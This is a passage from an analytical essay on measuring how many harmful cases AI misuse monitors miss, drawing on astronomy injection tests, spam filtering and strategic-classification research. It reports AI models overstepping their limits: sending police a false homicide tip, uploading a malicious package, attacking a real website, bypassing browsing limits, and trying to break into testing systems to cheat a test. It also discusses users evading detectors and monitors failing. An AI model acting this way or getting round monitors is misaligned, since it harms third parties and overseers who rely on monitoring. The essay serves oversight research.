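
In an injection test, the team running a detector plants known examples in the stream and counts how many the system finds. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues did this with the test-camera images in Data Preview 1. They added artificial points of light to the images, ran the subtraction and detection software, and checked whether it detected them. It recovered more than 95% of those with a signal-to-noise ratio above 6. (The ratio compares a source's brightness with the typical noise, so the usual 5-sigma cut corresponds to a ratio of 5.)

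The figure means little without the brightness limit. If a source's true signal-to-noise ratio is exactly at the cut of 5, random noise pushes it below the cut about half the time, and fainter sources are missed more often. An AI company has to make a similar choice about how explicit its planted threats should be. Its system might find 98% of messages that name a victim and a weapon but only 40% of those that hint at an attack. An average of the two rates depends on the mix of messages the company planted, so the company should report each rate separately.

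A test can also count a planted source as found when the software has responded to something else. In one simulation, *DETECT* added a galaxy to artificial Rubin images and then a star on the galaxy's outskirts. When the galaxy was faint, the software detected bright stars and missed faint ones, as it should. When the galaxy was brighter than about magnitude 13, the measured ratio exceeded 5 however faint the star was, even at magnitude 27, which is far too faint for Rubin to detect in a single exposure. The software had subtracted the galaxy badly and would have reported a detection there even without a star.

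Similarly, a classifier that flags every mention of a rifle will find every planted threat that involves a rifle. To check for this, the company can pair each planted threat with a harmless conversation in similar words, perhaps about a hunting trip. If the classifier flags 95% of the threats and 90% of the harmless conversations, the 95% is very weak evidence that it can recognize threats.

The main attraction of injection tests is that they take little work. If a company plants 200 harmful conversations and the system finds 180, the estimated recall is 90%, plus or minus about 4 percentage points. The planted cases should enter at the first stage and stay in until a reviewer has decided, because every stage misses some. In the earlier cascade example, the software passed 93 of 100 harmful conversations to reviewers, who would miss about 15 of those at the laboratory miss rate. Testing only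 the software would therefore give a recall of 93%, although the whole process finds about 78%.

Rubin's 95%, likewise, covers only detection and not the classifier that came next.

That classifier's failure on variable stars, which nobody had injected, shows the main weakness of injection tests. People can plant only the kinds of case they have thought of, and these are usually the kinds they trained the classifier to find. Suppose staff can imagine the kinds that make up 60% of harmful conversations, and the system finds 95% of those but only 30% of the rest. True recall is then 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 30%, or 69%, but the injection test would give 95%. Planting more cases of the kinds staff can imagine would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

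The company can narrow the gap by asking people who did not build the classifier, such as clinicians or former detectives, to write the planted cases, and by keeping those cases out of the training data. But the company cannot tell from the test how much of the gap remains.

### Checking what the system left alone

A random sample of unflagged conversations can include harm that nobody imagined, as long as the person reading it recognises it as harm. The difficulty is the size of the sample. If one unflagged conversation in 100,000 is harmful, the chance that *n* random ones include at least one harmful conversation is

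1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^*n*

This reaches 95% when *n* is about 300,000. At 30 seconds each, reading them would take 2,500 hours, or more than a year of one person's work.

Even then, the estimate would be rough. A sample of 300,000 would contain three harmful conversations on average, but it could easily contain one or five. To get the standard error down to 20% of the estimate, reviewers would have to find about 25 cases, which means reading 2.5 million conversations. A better detector makes the job harder. If the system finds 90 of the 100 harmful conversations among 10 million, only one unflagged conversation in a million is harmful, and the sample would need three million conversations to contain three harmful ones on average.

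By the 3/*n* rule, if 300,000 random conversations include no harmful ones, the rate is probably below one in 100,000, or about 100 misses a day in a stream of 10 million. If reviewers confirm 90 harmful conversations a day, recall is then at least 90/190, or 47%. This is a weak lower bound, but reviewing only flagged conversations can't provide one.

A company can reduce the work by sampling more heavily where it expects misses. Suppose 100 harmful conversations are among 10 million unflagged ones. Of these, 80 are in the 100,000 that scored just below the threshold, and the other 20 are scattered among the remaining 9.9 million. The company doesn't know this. It reads 14,000 conversations from the group just below the threshold and 72,000 from the rest, then weights each harmful case by the number of conversations it stands for:

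estimated misses = 7.1 × (cases found just below the threshold) + 137.5 × (cases found in the rest)

The weights are 100,000/14,000 and 9,900,000/72,000. Reviewers would typically find about 11 harmful conversations among the 86,000 they read, and scaling that up without the weights would give an estimate of about 1,300 misses in the whole stream. With the weights, the estimate is correct on average, and its standard error is the same as for a simple random sample of 300,000, which would take more than three times as much reading.

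However, most of what the company learns is about near misses. About six times in seven, reviewers would find nothing in the 72,000 conversations sampled from the rest, and the company would report about 80 misses. By the 3/*n* rule, the rest could still contain up to about 400. A threat in slang that the classifier never learnt may score close to zero, where the company samples most thinly. Reviewers will also miss harm that is visible only across several conversations if they read only one.

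All 86,000 conversations belong to people whom the system had no reason to suspect. To limit the intrusion, a language model could read the sample first, with names removed, and pass only suspicious conversations to reviewers. If the model finds 80% of planted cases, the company can divide the number of harmful conversations found by 0.8 to correct for those the model missed. But this correction has the same weakness as injection tests, since the model may do much worse on kinds of harm that nobody planted.

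When a company knows what it is looking for, it can search everything instead of a sample. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* describes such a search for cases where models had reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public library, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. Even if 40 of the 481 million transcripts had contained such incidents, a random sample of 300,000 would have had only about a 2.5% chance of including one.

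### Cases that come to light elsewhere

A survey can also measure its recall against other surveys' discoveries. If another telescope found 200 supernovae in the same part of the sky and the survey found 150 of them independently, its recall for that kind of supernova is about 75%. The true figure is probably lower, because both telescopes find bright supernovae more easily and neither list includes the ones that both missed. Earlier examples include the supernova that an amateur reported before the Zwicky team did, and the near-Earth objects in Rubin's data that were first reported to the international register from other observations.

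An event found by another survey was not necessarily detectable in a system's earlier data. *DETECT* checked Rubin's test images at the positions of 15 transients, including the supernova SN 2025brs, which the Zwicky facility found about 75 days after Rubin had photographed its galaxy. The Rubin image had a signal-to-noise ratio of 5.65 at that position, high enough to count as a detection. But the ratio was above 5 across most of the galaxy, so the signal probably came from a bad image subtraction and was not an early sign of the explosion.

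DETECT deals with this by injecting sources of known brightness at other places in the galaxy with similar background light. It then repeats the subtraction to see how bright a source must be for its detection to be trustworthy. In the team's tests, most false positives had ratios between 5 and 10, and none were above 10.

For an AI company, the closest equivalent to another survey is police investigations. Suppose that over a year police identify 40 people who planned attacks and had used the company's chatbot, and that the company had already flagged 26 of them. Its recall for this group is 65%, although with only 40 cases the true figure could be from about 50% to 80%. The company should exclude cases that the police learnt of from its own referrals, since it had flagged all of those. It should also check whether the other 14 people wrote anything that could have served as a warning, because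 it could not have detected someone who asked only for help with a CV.

Misses need to be counted separately at each stage. In the Tumbler Ridge case, the classifier succeeded, but the outcome at the referral stage was a miss under OpenAI's present criteria.

User reports cover different failures. A customer will probably complain if an agent deletes the wrong files, but a user has no reason to complain about a chatbot that helped convince them of a government plot. Police cases and complaints are both biased towards harm that somebody noticed, so neither can replace random checks.

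### Testing ChatGPT's alerts to parents

Outside researchers can also run injection tests without access to a company's systems. In October 2026 the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the watchdog Common Sense Media, published a test of the alerts that OpenAI sends to parents when a teenager's conversations suggest serious danger. The alerts cover suicide, self-harm, violence and, under changes announced in August, eating disorders. Parents get them only if they have linked their account to the teenager's.

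The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* describes a test with more than a dozen new free accounts, each linked to a parent's account before any conversation began. Testers played four teenagers in crisis: a 14-year-old asking for a plan to end her life, a 13-year-old who wanted to cut herself more deeply, and two with eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and all included explicit disclosures. OpenAI aims to alert parents within an hour, but none of the accounts produced an alert, either within that time or later.

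The institute did receive four alerts during a longer test of how ChatGPT responds to crises. It ran this test over several weeks on two linked accounts registered to 13-year-olds, one before and one after OpenAI launched its special mode for teenagers on 18 August.

| | Before the launch | After the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 990 | 450 |
| Prompts that psychiatrists said warranted crisis resources | 541 | 251 |
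| Alerts received | 2 | 2 |
| Delay | 3 hours and 3 days after the first crisis-level disclosure | Within an hour of testing on the topic |

Three of the alerts concerned suicide or self-harm and one an eating disorder. The two later alerts did not give the time of the conversation that triggered them, and OpenAI sent no more as the crisis conversations continued. The institute concludes that an alert depends on an account's accumulated history rather than how serious a single disclosure is.

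OpenAI spokesperson Eric Porterfield disputes the method in NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), saying that a link between accounts takes several hours to become active and that the researchers had not waited long enough. OpenAI told the institute that the wait was about three hours, and later added this to its help page. The institute then found that some of its accounts had been linked for less than three hours and others for longer. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, told NPR that several accounts past the waiting period had still produced no alert.

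OpenAI's objection is fair, but it explains only part of the result. If five accounts were past the waiting period and none produced an alert, the true chance of an alert could still be as high as 45%. The test therefore doesn't rule out that the system sometimes works on new accounts, but even 45% would be a poor rate for disclosures this explicit. The delay also leaves a gap in protection. Before OpenAI changed its help page, a parent who linked the accounts because of a crisis that evening could reasonably have been reassured by the lack of alerts.

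The claim about account history is weaker. The accounts that produced alerts had long histories, but they had also been linked for weeks and were on paid plans, while the dedicated test used free accounts. Any of these differences could matter. The system sent four alerts for 792 serious prompts, but that does not mean its recall was 0.5%, because nobody would want 792 separate alerts about two children. It eventually sent an alert for both accounts.

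In some cases, not sending an alert may have been the right decision. The suicidal 14-year-old in the test lived with an abusive father, and one of the testers' messages said the writer's father would kill them if ChatGPT contacted him. A careful reviewer might decide against alerting that father, though the child would still need help from someone else. The tests also counted only misses, so a system that alerted parents at every mention of death would have passed.

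OpenAI could settle most of this with its own injection test. The test would need accounts on both free and paid plans that had been linked for at least a week, some with ordinary homework histories and some with earlier crises.

### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers failures by the AI system itself. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that was supposed to require a fee or access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified so far had minimal real-world impact and that it notified each agency.

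The sensitive form was for sending the Philadelphia police tips about an unsolved killing. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, and on 18 July 2026 it reached the page with this form. It submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the site gave no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that, according to the police, the tip was marked as spam and never reached investigators.

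Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company disclosed it publicly on 9 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

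Outside evidence was little help because no user was present to complain and the spam filter hid the tip from the people most likely to question it. Anthropic had told Claude not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. A monitor that checked the model's actions only against those instructions might have passed this one. Reading a random sample of the test logs and asking whether each action was acceptable could have exposed it much earlier, but only if the sample was large enough to include it.

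### Time to detection

A simple measure of recall would count the false tip as found. Time to detection needs its own measure, and the easiest is the share of cases the system finds within a given time.

Suppose a company plants 100 cases. Its system flags 60 within an hour, 20 more within a day and 10 more within a month, and it never flags the last 10. Recall is 60% after an hour, 80% after a day and 90% after a month. The company could instead report a median time to detection of under an hour, but that figure would cover only the 90 cases the system found.

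Delays in real incidents are even easier to understate, because the slowest cases are still missing from the record. A report on unintended actions written in August 2026 would have left out the Philadelphia tip. Planted cases avoid this problem because the company knows when each one began. The company should revise its earlier figures for real incidents as old cases surface.

How quickly a problem must be found and reported depends on what people can still do about it. An alert that reaches a parent three days after a suicidal message may be far too late, but Anthropic found the false tip after 72 days and was still able to notify the police and change its tests.

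The starting point of a reporting deadline also matters. Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026) reports that the White House now requires AI companies to report security incidents. A deadline that started when the company discovered the incident would have covered only the last 11 of the 83 days between the tip and its public disclosure. Such a rule speeds up reporting but gives companies no reason to look for incidents sooner, and it might even discourage them from looking.

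### What a public report should contain

An outsider could judge a company's monitoring fairly well from the following figures, with separate counts for each broad kind of harm.

| Figures | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Conversations and accounts screened, flagged, reviewed and confirmed | Precision, and how much the system sends to reviewers |
| Planted cases: how many, who wrote them and the share found | Recall for known kinds of harm |
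| Unflagged conversations checked: how many, how the company chose them and how many were harmful | An upper limit on misses |
| Cases that police, users or researchers brought to light, and how many the system had already flagged | Recall for harm that others noticed |
| Share of planted and real cases found within an hour, a day and a month | Whether detection comes early enough to help |
| Bans and police referrals, with known outcomes and successful appeals | How often the company acts against the wrong person |
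| Dates of changes to thresholds, policies and classifiers | Whether two periods are comparable |

OpenAI's first Community Safety Report, due in early 2027, will cover violence prevention, other community safety issues and the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, according to Sina's *OpenAI将于2027年初发布首份安全报告* (2026). Effectiveness is the most promising part, because measuring it properly requires some estimate of misses. But OpenAI could interpret effectiveness more narrowly and report, for example, how often ChatGPT refuses dangerous requests in tests. That would be useful but would not show how many dangerous users the monitoring misses. The only figure OpenAI has released in advance is the number of police referrals, which belongs in the sixth row of the table. It did not release the outcomes of those referrals.

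The numbers will also be hard to interpret because the report covers July to December 2026, and on 30 October OpenAI announced several new safeguards that would arrive over the following weeks. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT’s limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) describes one that lets ChatGPT end a chat automatically when a user seems to be fixating on violence. If this happens several times, OpenAI may temporarily suspend the account. Users whose chats end early have less opportunity to write something worse, so flags could fall in November even if just as many people were planning violence. Monthly figures, with the dates of the changes, would at least let readers look for such a drop.

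Publishing some of these figures in too much detail could help people evade detection. A company could publish its recall for threats of violence but show the wordings its classifier missed only to an outside auditor.

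## Why AI users adapt and the sky does not

Publishing the wordings a classifier misses is risky because people can read the list and change what they write. Astronomers publish their classifiers' failures freely because doing so does not affect the objects they observe.

### Drift and adaptation

Drift is a change in the data over time, intended or not, that makes a trained classifier less accurate. Adaptation is people changing their behaviour in response to the detector.

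Sky surveys have plenty of drift. A new camera has its own faulty pixels, new reference images bring new subtraction errors, and satellites leave more trails as companies launch more of them. Bonnet-Guerrini and colleagues add changes in the atmosphere, and note that artefacts vary so much between surveys that they are hard to simulate. Rehemtulla and colleagues say that much of the software that picks out promising candidates is also brittle and can fail just because some of its input is missing. Moving a classifier to another telescope causes similar problems all at once.

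The classifier causes none of these changes. Rubin's early classifier rejected nearly every variable star, but this did not affect how the stars varied, so the team could collect examples, retrain, and expect the improvement to last until the equipment changed again. The classifier does affect which objects astronomers follow up, and therefore which labelled examples they have later.

AI providers have to deal with drift too. A new model phrases its replies differently, or a launch in another country brings in users who write in another language. Accuracy can therefore fall even when nobody is trying to avoid the detector. Drift is the more likely cause if accuracy also falls on harmless conversations, while adaptation is more likely if it falls only on harmful ones soon after a wave of bans.

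### Spammers who know the filter

This difference showed up early in spam filtering. Fawcett complained in 2003 that most researchers treated spam as a fixed text-sorting problem, when real spam is a changing stream. *Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) pointed out that methods built for data that changes over time don't allow the change to be "a function of the classifier itself".

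One model treats spam filtering as a game between a filter and a spammer. The filter adds up the evidence from each word and blocks a message if the total is high enough. The spammer finds the cheapest set of changes that would get the message through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. A better filter can account for these changes by checking whether an innocent-looking message could be an altered version of a likely spam message.

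The team tested this on 2,412 genuine messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list, with simulated spammers who could make a limited number of changes.

| Filter and spam | Spam missed (of 481) | Genuine messages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary filter, unaltered spam | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary filter, altered spam | 481 | 2 |
| Filter that anticipates the changes, altered spam | 93 | 0 |

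Recall fell from 80% to zero, and anticipation restored it. To imitate ordinary drift, the team also trained the filters on this collection and tested them on a different one. The results were only slightly worse than when the training and test data matched.

The simulation probably exaggerates both the ordinary filter's failure and the improved filter's success. The simulated spammers had every detail of the filter, and the improved filter was built with exact information about which changes they could make. With a different set of permitted changes, the ordinary filter missed 408 spam messages and the improved one still missed 164.

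### People who respond to a published rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied a broader case in which everyone may respond, including people who deserve a good result. In their example, a school learns that pupils from homes with many books do well, and starts to admit pupils on that basis. Parents can then fill an attic with books that nobody reads to improve their children's chances of admission.

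In their model, an organisation publishes a classifier *f*, and each person may change their features from *x* to *y* at a cost *c*(*x*, *y*). Acceptance counts as +1 and rejection as −1, so a rejected person gains 2 by getting accepted and will change if the cost is below 2. The organisation wants to maximise

Pr[*h*(*x*) = *f*(Δ(*x*))]

where *h*(*x*) is the right answer for the person's original features and Δ(*x*) is what the person presents after responding. In other words, the rule should give the right answer about who people were before they changed anything.

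When costs have a simple form, the solution is to raise the threshold. Suppose the school wants families that started with at least 100 books, and any family would buy up to 40 more for a place. The school should ask for 140. A family with 100 books will buy the other 40, but a family with 99 would need 41, so it won't buy any. The school gets the right pupils, though some deserving families pay for books they didn't want. For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues proved that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding the best rule as computationally intractable.

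Adjusting the alert threshold works less well for an AI monitor than for an astronomical survey. Harmful users have a reason to change their behaviour, but most harmless users never think about the detector. If a company lowers its threshold to catch people who have learnt to look a little less suspicious, it also flags harmless people who changed nothing.

Hardt and colleagues' other lesson applies better to AI monitoring. A detector should rely on signals that a harmful user can't change without giving up part of what they want. The researchers tested their method on 7,076 reviews from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. They treated a review's length as easy to change, but a link or phone number as hard to give up, because the spam earns less without it. Their classifier beat a standard one even when they simulated only a little gaming and misjudged how hard some features were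 to change.

### Predictions that change the outcome

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) generalised the problem to any prediction that affects what it predicts. If a bank charges a borrower a high interest rate because it thinks they are likely to default, the rate itself makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case. The main difference is that Perdomo and colleagues don't model what each person wants and instead assume that the data respond smoothly to the model, according to *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025).

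Using a model with settings θ results in data *D*(θ). Ordinary machine learning measures a model's average error on fixed data, but Perdomo and colleagues measure it on *D*(θ) and call this the performative risk. A model is performatively stable if retraining it on *D*(θ) produces the same model.

A made-up monitor shows when retraining settles down. Suppose the best weight for some warning sign is 10 when nobody is responding to the monitor. Each unit of weight in the current version leads some users to avoid the sign, which lowers the best weight for the next version by half a unit:

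next weight = 10 − 0.5 × current weight

The weights in successive versions are 10, 5, 7.5 and 6.25, approaching a stable point of 6.67. If users respond twice as strongly, the 0.5 becomes 1 and the weights alternate between 10 and 0 forever, because the company drops the sign when nobody shows it any more, and then users go back to it.

Perdomo and colleagues proved more generally that retraining converges if people respond mildly enough to changes in the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. Otherwise, it may never converge. Dalvi and colleagues had already seen retraining fail to converge when they let their filter and spammers take turns adapting to each other. In the simplest version of the game, the filter's performance kept alternating between two levels.

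Stability doesn't guarantee that a monitor works well. If a company labels only the cases its detector flags, and every harmful user has learnt to avoid the detector, retraining will give the company no reason to change it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows, more generally, that a predictor can shape events and still make predictions that match them, so a good match doesn't show that the predictor is useful. The theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same user behaviour, which is doubtful if users remember earlier versions.

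### When 30% of harmful users adapt

If its stages made independent errors, the three-stage cascade from the earlier example found 95 of the 100 harmful conversations among 10 million a day, with 49 false alarms. Suppose each harmful user has one conversation a day, and 30% of them change their behaviour so that the cascade no longer detects them. Recall falls to 0.7 × 95%, or about 67%. The last column shows what would happen if those users had stopped instead.

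| | Before | 30% adapt | 30% stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations found | 95 | 67 | 67 |
| False alarms | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Precision | 66% | 58% | 58% |
| Harmful conversations missed | 5 | 33 | 3 |
| Recall | 95% | 67% | 95% |

The company can see only the first three rows, which are the same whether users adapt to the detector or stop misusing the system. A manager could honestly report that confirmed misuse had fallen by 30% since the new detector arrived, even though harm had not fallen at all. The manager would be unlikely to suspect this from the drop in precision from 66% to 58%, which could have many causes.

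Counts of confirmed cases are therefore best read as minimums. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses a monitor to detect AI models cheating in tests. AISI checked the monitor against examples that people had identified, but still treats its counts as minimums because the monitor may miss some cases.

Planted cases wouldn't reveal the problem either, at least at first. They resemble the harmful conversations of the time when staff wrote them, so the cascade would still find 95% of them. Random checks would reveal it, but only with a very large sample. Three million unflagged conversations would contain about ten harmful ones if users had adapted and about one if they had stopped.

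The real loss could also be worse than 30%, because people who plan carefully are probably more likely to adapt, and they may include the most dangerous users.

### How much people adapt

The 30% is an assumption, and the evidence on real behaviour is uneven. Spam has the clearest history. Dalvi and colleagues report that simple filters worked well at first, but spammers learnt to fool them and found new tricks each time the filters improved. They also cite similar contests in computer intrusion and fraud, where offenders learn to avoid whatever gave them away before. These examples show that adaptation is common where people make money from repeated attempts, but they don't give a rate an AI company could use.

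Some users respond to an account ban more crudely, by coming back under another account. The Tumbler Ridge shooter did this, and OpenAI's system for catching banned users missed the second account. We can't tell from one case how often this happens.

The best evidence on AI misuse is about how hard it is to get around a model's safeguards. According to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, from December 2025, the institute's testers could still get past the safeguards of every system they tested. But the time they needed to find a general way past them rose roughly 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours.

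In Dalvi and colleagues' model, people adapt only when the gain is worth the effort, so needing several hours of expert work will deter someone acting on impulse but not a determined group. The estimate of several hours is for the first person to find a method, and once that person shares it, the next may need much less time. It also applies to safeguards that block replies, which are easier to test against than a monitor that silently flags an account.

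The monitored system can also change. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make it possible to monitor frontier models are weakening.

### Unknown intent and missing labels

Even if users didn't adapt, an AI company would find it harder than astronomers do to learn whether its flags were right. A spectrum usually settles what a transient is, but often no comparable observation can settle what a person intends. Reviewers can become fairly confident about the novelist's intent by reading every message the novelist has sent, but messages like the Brazilian farmer's can stay ambiguous. Users may also be unsure of their own intentions or change them later, whereas a supernova's type is fixed before its light reaches the telescope.

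Some labels will therefore stay uncertain no matter how much reviewers read. Recording them as uncertain is better than forcing a yes or no, because a classifier trained on forced answers will learn the reviewers' guesses as if they were facts.

Acting on a flag can also make it harder to tell whether the flag was right. Taking a spectrum has no effect on the supernova, but a call to the police may prevent the attack that would have confirmed the flag. Suppose a company refers 100 people, 20 of whom would have attacked someone, and the police stop 15 of those 20. Only five attacks happen, so a company that judges its referrals by outcomes would conclude that 5% were correct, when 20% were.

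If the company then retrains its classifier on those outcomes, the classifier will estimate the risk from similar users at a quarter of its true level. That is below the 9% referral threshold from the earlier example, so the company would stop referring them. The attacks would return, the next round of training would restore the 20% estimate, and the referrals would start again. This cycle would repeat endlessly, as in the monitor example, but here people would get hurt in every second round.

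*Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) deals with this by comparing outcomes with and without a system in use, which Perdomo and colleagues' framework does not do. In principle, a company could make that comparison by acting on a random half of its flags. That is reasonable for choosing between two versions of a warning message, but ignoring half of the credible murder threats to get better data would be indefensible.

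In serious cases, the company has to use evidence from before the harm, such as whether the police found a weapon or a written plan. That evidence will often be incomplete, and a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the person was harmless. Using it is still much better than counting every prevented attack as a false alarm.

False alarms also limit how a company can make up for lost recall. Suppose it lowers the threshold and each day catches 15 of the 28 or so harmful conversations that adaptation had hidden, but also raises 450 more false alarms. An observatory with spare time might accept 30 wasted exposures for each extra supernova. For the company, each false alarm means a stranger reads someone's private messages, and a few could lead to a wrongful ban or worse.

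### Ways to respond

**Frequent retraining** shortens the time that adapted users go undetected. Suppose users need a week to adapt, and each retraining restores recall to 95%. If the company retrains every four weeks, recall is 95% for the first week and 67% for the other three, averaging about 74%. Retraining every two weeks raises the average to 81%. But retraining needs labelled examples of the new behaviour, which the old detector doesn't flag. Without another source of cases, the company would retrain on users who hadn't adapted and get much the same detector again. It should also keep its old examples, since people may return to old behaviour once the detector no longer catches it.

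Using varied signals makes avoidance harder. If 30% of harmful users evade one detector and 30% evade a second, independently, only 9% evade both. With ordinary misses included, flagging whatever either detector finds would raise recall from 67% to about 89%. It could also double the false alarms to 98 a day, so precision would drop to just under half. The gain depends on users evading each detector independently, and a single change in behaviour may defeat both if they use the same text. A second detector helps most if it relies on something that is hard to change, as the links and phone numbers were for the review spammers.

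**Random review** is the only one of these measures that users can't escape by lowering their scores, because the company picks conversations regardless of score. It is far too slow to find most harmful users, but it can supply the missing examples for retraining, as can cases from police and outside researchers.

Account-level evidence makes adapting harder because someone who changes how they write today can't change what they wrote last month. It fails when the person opens a new account, which has no history. A company could watch new accounts more closely for a few weeks, though most of them belong to harmless people. The longer histories needed for everyone else reduce privacy, as described earlier.

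None of these measures would restore the original 95% by itself. I would start with random review, even on a small scale, because without it the company can't tell whether the others are working.

### Secrecy and openness

The remaining response is to limit what users know about the detector, but Hardt and colleagues warned that secrecy "is not a robust solution". Details can leak, and outsiders can learn a lot by watching which cases the classifier accepts. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) describes how volunteers collected people's credit scores to try to reconstruct the secret formula used by the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

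Ghalme and colleagues also showed that secrecy can make a classifier less accurate. They define the "price of opacity" as the error when people respond to their best guess at the rule, minus the error when they respond to the rule itself. Suppose a bank approves scores of 640 and above, expecting creditworthy applicants to raise their scores to that level. If those applicants think the bar is 638, they will stop there, and the bank will reject them all. A two-point error affects many people because they all stop at the same score. Hiding the rule also leaves the bank unable to predict how applicants will respond.

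*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for rules that change over time. In its model, people can't see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. In the worst case, this can multiply the decision-maker's mistakes by roughly 1/(1 − γ), where γ is closer to 1 the longer people remember old rules. If γ is 0.9, that is about ten times as many mistakes.

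These results are a good reason to publish the rules for loans or university places, but a weaker reason to publish a misuse detector. Many of the bank's applicants deserve a loan, so when they guess the rule wrongly, the bank may reject people it should have accepted. When someone planning an attack guesses wrongly about a detector, the company catches them, which is what it wants. Ghalme and colleagues acknowledge that the price of opacity can be negative, and deliberate misuse is probably such a case. Shao and colleagues assume that people can see all the past rules, whereas an AI company may never have revealed any.

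Secrecy does hurt harmless users. The novelist can't avoid a false flag, or argue against one, without some idea of what the company is looking for. Secrecy also hurts some people more than others. In Ghalme and colleagues' experiments with loan data, it did the most harm to people with few social connections, who had fewer examples to learn from. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024) describes other work in which unequal access to such examples led to unfair results across groups.

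The company can reasonably publish what it prohibits, what it may do about a breach and how to appeal, while keeping the detector's signals and thresholds confidential. It should still assume that some of these confidential details will leak, and plan to change them.

Confidentiality also prevents anyone outside an AI company from noticing mistakes in its detectors. In astronomy, Rehemtulla and colleagues urge researchers to share their code and training sets and to agree on standard tests. They complain that studies of transient classifiers use such different data that fair comparisons are rarely possible. Although astronomers fall short of their own ideal, outsiders can at least find mistakes, as they could with Rubin's low scores for variable stars.

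Outside auditors could do part of that job under confidentiality by testing several companies' detectors on the same private set of cases. They would need to replace the set regularly, because a company could otherwise tune its detector to the test. Rehemtulla and colleagues say that no test set can replace a trial on live data, so auditors would also need some access to real traffic.

### Users and systems that don't adapt

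Many harmful users don't adapt to monitoring, so astronomy's methods can still be useful even though they assume a target that doesn't respond. Some people don't know that anyone monitors their conversations, and others are too angry or distressed to care. The man in Florida told ChatGPT outright that he would kill his former girlfriend.

Users in crisis often do not try to hide it. A person losing touch with reality, for example, has no reason to disguise their beliefs from a detector, because they think the beliefs are true. A careful estimate of recall for these users may therefore stay roughly right for months, unless fear of the police makes them say less.

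Accidental failures by AI systems are even closer to the astronomical case. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes among the things that monitoring should detect, alongside unauthorised actions. An agent that misreads an instruction and deletes the wrong folder isn't responding to the monitor. Its mistakes may change when the company releases a new model, much as artefacts change with a new camera, and the company can treat that as drift. Unlike astronomers, who can't repeat a supernova, engineers can run the same task again, and their logs usually show what the user asked for and what the agent deleted.

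AISI once gave a model a computer-security test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. The model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but a system that keeps looking for ways around an obstacle might also find a way around a monitor. Developers could accidentally make this more likely by training a model to avoid its monitor's flags, because that training rewards unflagged misbehaviour as much as good behaviour.

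A company should therefore measure recall separately for accidents, people in crisis and deliberate misuse, and repeat each measurement on its own schedule. For accidents, a new test with each model release may be enough. For deliberate misuse, the company needs a new estimate after every wave of bans or major change to the detector, using planted cases that reflect the latest behaviour its reviewers have found.
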